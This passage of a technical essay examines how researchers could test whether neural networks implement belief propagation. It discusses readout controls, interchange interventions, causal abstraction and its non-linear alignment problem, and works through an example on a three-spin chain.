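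Small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models contain readable belief states. Looking for them in pretrained language models is harder because the exact posterior for natural text is unknown. One workaround is to give the model sequences from a known hidden Markov model instead.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* found a readable belief in OLMo-2-1B that edits could not change as expected. It also reports successful edits on two kinds of three-state process. In one, the latest token almost identifies the hidden state, so a table of which token follows which predicts nearly as well as possible. In the other, good prediction requires tracking a belief over many tokens. In both cases, replacing the full activation vector, its main directions of variation, or only the directions found by the readout steered the output. This shows that later computation depends on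 these directions, but not how the model arrived at the belief. The sequences were also not natural text.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs about natural text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The method grouped these features and found 13 candidate groups whose activations might fill a belief triangle like the one for Mess3, or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

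The shape alone is weak evidence, because several unrelated features can together cover such a region. If the position inside it encodes a belief, it should predict something that no single feature does. Three of the 13 candidates had a highly significant predictive advantage over single features near the corners, and four had one in the interior. At least six had neither. The interior results matter more because a point there represents uncertainty between several states, while a point near a corner could be a simple label. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

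Another approach puts a known hidden variable into realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a design in which a language model writes ordinary prose while experimenters steer it along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions. The direction changes according to a Markov chain that they choose. If they also calculated each token's probability under all eight directions, the forward algorithm would give the exact belief about the current direction.

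All of these experiments look for beliefs, and none of them tests for messages.

### Attribution graphs are not factor graphs

Researchers also draw attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a language model influence one another and the output as the model processes one prompt. To draw one, they usually replace parts of the model with an approximation made of more interpretable features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers these replacement models in its survey of methods for finding circuits, the groups of connected features that produce a behaviour.

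Attribution graphs resemble factor graphs mostly in appearance. A node in an attribution graph is a feature with one definite activation, such as 1.5, while a variable in a factor graph has several possible values and a probability for each. An edge in an attribution graph is a signed contribution to a sum, while a factor is a table that scores every combination of its variables' values.

If feature C receives twice the activation of A minus the activation of B, then on a prompt where A is 1.5 and B is 0.5, the edges into C have strengths 3.0 and −0.5. On another prompt, where A is inactive, the edge from A disappears although no weight has changed. In a factor graph, a new input changes the evidence but not the other factors. A missing edge in a factor graph means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. This is a property of the whole distribution, so it can't be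 determined from one prompt.

Influence in an attribution graph also runs only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas BP generally sends messages both ways along each edge. Eaton's lifting could turn the calculation behind an attribution graph into a factor graph, but every variable would have a single certain value, and the factor graph would again be a relabelling of the calculation.

### Why a dense network need not mirror a sparse graph

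One argument for expecting factor graphs inside language models is that the world seems to have sparse structure. A few objects, people and topics explain most of a text, and each interacts directly with only a few others. A model that predicts text well might then contain the same sparse graph.

This does not follow, because a sparse graph can produce dense dependencies among the observed variables. If one hidden topic influences 100 words, the graph needs only 100 edges, but summing out the topic generally makes all 4,950 pairs of words dependent. A network can predict the words through a representation of the topic or through many direct associations between them, and the training loss measures only the quality of the predictions.

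Learning an explicit graph is also difficult. Twenty variables have 190 possible connections and therefore 2¹⁹⁰ possible undirected graphs, and gradient descent can't switch a connection on or off in small steps. The natural remedy is to give every possible connection an adjustable strength, which turns the problem into training a dense network. Dense networks also suit current hardware, which multiplies full matrices much faster than irregular sparse ones. And real text has many minor regularities that a small, simple graph would leave out.

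Dense weights are not evidence against a hidden graph either. The transformers that stored beliefs about independent processes in nearly perpendicular directions were ordinary dense networks, and that structure was visible only in the right coordinates.

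## Tests of whether the description predicts anything new

A neural network's equations already determine its output for every input, so a description in terms of belief propagation (BP) can't be more accurate than they are. But it can predict how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input or to a change in its activations. A correct prediction is good evidence for the description only if simpler explanations would have predicted something else.

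### Controls for readouts

A readout may succeed because it has learned the answers itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of readout to predict it. A readout can predict these labels only by memorising them, so how much better it does on the real labels, which they called selectivity, is more informative than its accuracy on the real labels alone.

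To test a readout of belief states, a researcher could assign a fixed random belief to every combination of the last three tokens. If the readout explains 95% of the variance in the real beliefs and 90% in the random ones, memorisation could account for most of its success. Shuffling the real beliefs among all inputs is simpler, but it is informative only if the researcher scores the readout on the inputs used to fit it, because no readout can predict shuffled beliefs for new inputs.

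The readout's capacity also has to be small relative to the amount of data. A linear readout of 64 activations has 65 adjustable numbers for each output, so it can match arbitrary labels on about 65 inputs but not on tens of thousands. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, lists later proposals, such as measuring how accuracy rises with the readout's complexity, and notes that researchers never agreed on which readouts are acceptable. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still covers control tasks, readout complexity and causal tests as separate topics. A cautious researcher would therefore report results for several classes of readout, starting with linear ones.

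The untrained baseline from the hidden Markov experiments guards against a different error, which is to credit training with information that random weights preserve.

Testing whether a readout finds messages requires inputs on which messages and beliefs vary separately. In the earlier chain of three spins, with couplings of 1 and a field of 1 on spin 1 only, spin 2 receives nothing from spin 3, so its belief determines its message to spin 3. If spin 3 also has a field of 1, half the log-odds at spin 2 rises from 0.66 to 1.32, but its message to spin 3 stays at 0.47. A readout that finds the belief but not the message will fail when spin 3 has a field.

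### Changing one message

A message may be readable and still have no effect on the output, so the next step is to change the message. In the same chain, with evidence only on spin 1, the message from spin 3 to spin 2 is 0. A researcher could replace it with 0.66, the value it would have if spin 3 had a field of 1. Under BP, the mean of spin 2 should then rise from 0.580 to 0.868 and that of spin 1 from 0.762 to 0.900. The mean of spin 3 should stay at 0.442, because the message spin 2 sends to spin 3 excludes the message from spin 3.

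The prediction covers the size of each change as well as its direction. Many edits could raise the means of spins 1 and 2, including some that merely disrupt the network, but few would produce these three numbers. An equally large edit in a random direction shows how much disruption alone can change the means. Taking the replacement value from a real input avoids pushing the activations into a range where the network does not normally operate.

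The belief patching described earlier meets only part of this standard, because the edits came after the last layer.

### Rivals that agree on ordinary inputs

A correct prediction from BP supports BP only over alternatives that predict something different. On the three-spin chain, BP gives means of 0.762, 0.580 and 0.442, while mean-field inference with the same couplings gives 0.959, 0.934 and 0.733. However, a trained network could have learned different couplings. With couplings of 0.395 and 0.818, and all fields multiplied by 0.771, mean-field inference gives the same three means as BP.

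BP on the wrong graph can match them too. If spin 3 is connected to spin 1 instead of spin 2, with a coupling of 0.66, all three means stay the same. The procedures separate when the evidence moves to spin 3:

| Procedure | Means with evidence on spin 1 | Means with evidence on spin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BP on the correct chain | 0.762, 0.580, 0.442 | 0.442, 0.580, 0.762 |
| Mean field with refitted couplings | 0.762, 0.580, 0.442 | 0.259, 0.670, 0.866 |
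| BP with spin 3 attached to spin 1 | 0.762, 0.580, 0.442 | 0.442, 0.336, 0.762 |

Observing spin 2, the middle spin, tests the graph more directly. If it is +1, the correct chain gives spin 3 a mean of 0.762 regardless of the field on spin 1. On the wrong graph, the mean is 0.559 if the field on spin 1 is +1, and 0 if it is −1.

Another rival explanation is that the network looks up recent contexts in a table. In the two-state hidden Markov model from the first section, we can call the states and their tokens A and B. The sequences AAAAB and BBBAB end in the same two tokens, so a table of two-token contexts gives the same answer for both. The exact belief in state A is 0.62 after the first and 0.15 after the second. Testing for a table of longer contexts requires sequences that differ only further back, which makes the difference in belief smaller and harder to detect.

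A comparison should fit the free parameters of each rival description to the same training inputs, then test the descriptions on new inputs chosen because their predictions differ. The filtering test on tree-structured data compared BP on different graphs this way. Other exact methods give the same outputs as BP on every input, so only the network's intermediate steps can distinguish them from BP.

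### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm, and the earlier definition of a precise correspondence follows the same pattern. It treats both as causal models, in which a fixed function computes each variable from others and an intervention overrides one or more of these functions. With τ translating states as before and a second map ω translating interventions, Geiger and colleagues start from the requirement

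τ( result of running the network under intervention i ) = result of running the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i in a stated set.

They give a small hand-built network for the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. Its inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Two hidden units compute the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so both are zero when the first pair matches. Two other units do the same for x₃ and x₄. The algorithm has two variables, B₁ and B₂, which represent whether each pair matches, and it outputs whether B₁ equals B₂.

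For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "different". Copying the first two hidden units from a run on (1, 0, 1, 0) changes their values from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Now neither pair appears to match, so the network should answer "same". The algorithm also answers "same" when B₁ changes. Researchers call this copying an interchange intervention because the new values come from another input.

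In the network trained on this task, the variables appeared only after a rotation. Researchers call any invertible change of coordinates used in this way an alignment map, and what counts as an implementation depends on which maps are permitted.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a second circuit, which computes whether the first pair of inputs matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair matches, but comparing the two values it does compute determines this. An invertible map therefore turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm. The corresponding interventions are complicated, because changing B₁ means replacing two of the circuit's functions at once.

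BP messages can appear in the same way. On the log-odds scale, the message to a spin at the end of a chain equals the spin's total log-odds minus its own field. If a network stores both numbers, a linear map can construct the message from them, even if the network looked up the total in a table of answers.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Without limits on the alignment map, the definition excludes almost nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

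- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

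They argue that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from other inputs, including inputs already under intervention. It therefore covers the interchange interventions that researchers normally use.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because the activations preserve the input, the map can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables and write it into a separate coordinate. The remaining coordinates keep the information that later steps need. When a researcher changes one of these values, the inverse map produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The construction requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting.

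Their experiments show that researchers can sometimes learn such maps in practice. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's most probable answer matches the algorithm's. The first network had three layers of 16 units and had learned to compare two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With a nonlinear map made from a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. When the network had random weights, accuracy with the most complex map still exceeded 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

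Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. They attribute this to the limited size of the maps they trained.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores one intermediate fact, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models. The maps even aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. These untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the solution must have come from the map.

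The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before and after that point, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This pattern favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them.

### Replies to the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the permissive definition. They argue that even a contrived map is enough to control one network on one fixed set of inputs. But researchers usually want to know how a network will behave on untested inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

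Sutter and colleagues found some support for this standard. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names were absent from the maps' training data. Ordinary test data from the same source would not have revealed this problem. For a map from activations to messages, the equivalent test would use longer sequences or new patterns of evidence.

Restricting the map to rotations does not remove the false matches that Sutter and colleagues describe in *Parasite Features*, and similar false matches could occur with messages. Suppose an activation p is +2 or −2 depending on the evidence at spin 4, and no later computation uses p. Another activation, s, is +1 or −1 and determines the network's answer about spin 3, which is not connected to spin 4.

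A rotation can combine these into a single coordinate, (p + s)/√2. Its value is −3/√2 for an input with p = −2 and s = −1, and 1/√2 for an input with p = 2 and s = −1. Copying the second value into the first run adds 2 to both activations. This changes s to +1 and reverses the answer about spin 3, so a message seems to travel from spin 4 to spin 3 although none does.

These results suggest two controls for any alignment with BP. The first is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. The second is to search for an algorithm that should be absent, such as BP with a message along an edge that the data-generating graph lacks. If either search succeeds as well as the original one, the original alignment is not evidence of BP. Both papers also recommend testing whether alignments generalise, because high accuracy under intervention is not enough by itself.

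### Fitting the graph and the algorithm together

The tests so far start from a proposed graph and algorithm, whereas the method in *Inferring Inference* estimates both from recorded activity. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues tested it on a simulated brain whose algorithm they knew. It was a recurrent network of rectifiers, with 1,000 hidden neurons and 500 output neurons. They trained it so that the output neurons encoded ten probabilities, each spread linearly across the population. The probabilities followed the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equation, the refinement of mean-field inference described earlier, on a random graph with about half of all possible connections. If x_i is the estimated probability that variable i is +1, the message from j to i is

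M = 2J·x_j + 4J²·(1 − 2x_i)·x_j·(1 − x_j)

The first term is the mean-field message, and the second is the reaction term. The method was not given this formula. It fitted 27 coefficients, one for each product of J, x_i and x_j raised to powers from 0 to 2. Only five of these are nonzero in the true function. A pure mean-field algorithm would have only one nonzero coefficient, so the fit can distinguish it from the algorithm with the reaction term.

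The data were the 500 output neurons' responses to changing inputs. Models with ten hidden variables gave the highest likelihood on test data, so the method correctly identified the number of variables. It also recovered how the neurons encoded these variables, how the inputs affected them and, for new inputs, how they changed over time.

The couplings and message coefficients were wrong at first, even though the model fitted the activity very well, partly because changes in one can offset changes in the other. For example, doubling every coupling has no effect on the activity if the coefficients of the J terms are halved and those of the J² terms are divided by four. Similarly, a change in how the neurons encode the hidden variables can offset a linear mixing of those variables. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues also found other directions in which the parameters could change with little effect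 on the predictions.

They reduced the first kind of ambiguity by removing unnecessary coefficients one at a time. The remaining coefficients and the couplings then matched the true values closely but not exactly. For the encoding, they relied on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, which gives their distribution a recognisable shape when the inputs cover the full range. A wide range of input strengths worked best. Weak inputs kept the dynamics nearly linear, so different algorithms looked alike, while very strong inputs pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and hid the effects of the couplings.

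The test was favourable in several ways. The method was given the correct form of the encoding and of the final update, along with the size of the noise. It also stored one number per variable, which is enough for TAP but not for BP's separate messages. The general framework allows several numbers per variable, so a version for BP is possible, but it would have more ambiguities to resolve.

This demonstration used only simulated recordings. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues expect real brains to require long recordings from many neurons responding to the same stimuli. The recordings would probably also need to be fast, because slower methods such as calcium imaging could blur successive messages together. Artificial networks avoid these problems, since researchers can record every activation without noise and choose any input. The method needs a shared message function, so a recurrent network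 or a transformer that reuses its weights would be a better first candidate than a standard transformer.

### A test on three variables

The three-spin chain is small enough to work through a complete test. The researcher fixes both couplings at 1 and trains a transformer encoder with one position per spin. Each position receives its spin's field, and the network learns from sampled states to predict the probability that each spin is +1. The test needs an encoder because a decoder could not send evidence back from spin 2 to spin 1.

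If the outputs are accurate, the researcher trains a readout for spin 2's belief, with the controls described above. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, one with a field of +1 on spin 1 and the other with −1. The mean of spin 2 is 0.580 on the first input and −0.580 on the second. The researcher copies the encoded belief at spin 2 from the second run into the first and leaves everything else unchanged. The copied value is held in all later layers because further rounds of inference would otherwise undo the edit.

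Before the edit, every procedure in the following table gives means of 0.762, 0.580 and 0.442. Afterwards, they predict different means for spins 1 and 3:

| Procedure | Spin 1 after the edit | Spin 3 after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| BP that stores beliefs and subtracts returning messages | 0.202 | −0.442 |
| Mean field with refitted couplings | 0.494 | −0.442 |
| One pass from spin 1 to spin 3 | 0.762 | −0.442 |
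| BP that stores every message separately | 0.762 | 0.442 |
| BP with spin 3 attached to spin 1 (stored beliefs) | 0.202 | 0.117 |

The first row follows from the exclusion rule. Half the log-odds at spin 2 is now −0.66, a total that still includes +0.66 from spin 1. The rule subtracts this contribution before spin 2 sends its message back, which leaves −1.325. The message to spin 1 is atanh(0.762 × tanh(−1.325)) = −0.795, so the new mean of spin 1 is tanh(1 − 0.795) = 0.202. Exact inference would give the same answer if spin 2 had received independent evidence strong enough to reverse its belief.

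Refitted mean-field inference multiplies the edited mean by the coupling and adds the result to the scaled field without subtracting anything, which gives tanh(0.771 − 0.395 × 0.580) = 0.494. Only spin 1 distinguishes the two procedures, because spin 3 had sent spin 2 no evidence for BP to exclude. Both procedures still make +1 the more probable value for spin 1, so interchange-intervention accuracy would miss the difference, and the researcher has to compare probabilities.

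If nothing changes at spins 1 and 3, the result is ambiguous. BP that stores every message separately computes beliefs only as final outputs, so changing a belief affects no other spin. But editing along a readout direction that the network never uses would give the same result. The researcher would then have to find and edit the messages, as in the earlier example.

The test also depends on strong couplings. With J = 0.2 and refitted mean-field couplings, the same procedure predicts a mean for spin 1 of 0.7361 under BP and 0.7364 under mean-field inference, a difference that ordinary training error would hide. With J = 1, a stronger edit makes the gap larger than in the table. If the edit makes spin 2 certain to be −1, BP predicts a mean of 0 for spin 1, and refitted mean-field inference predicts 0.358.
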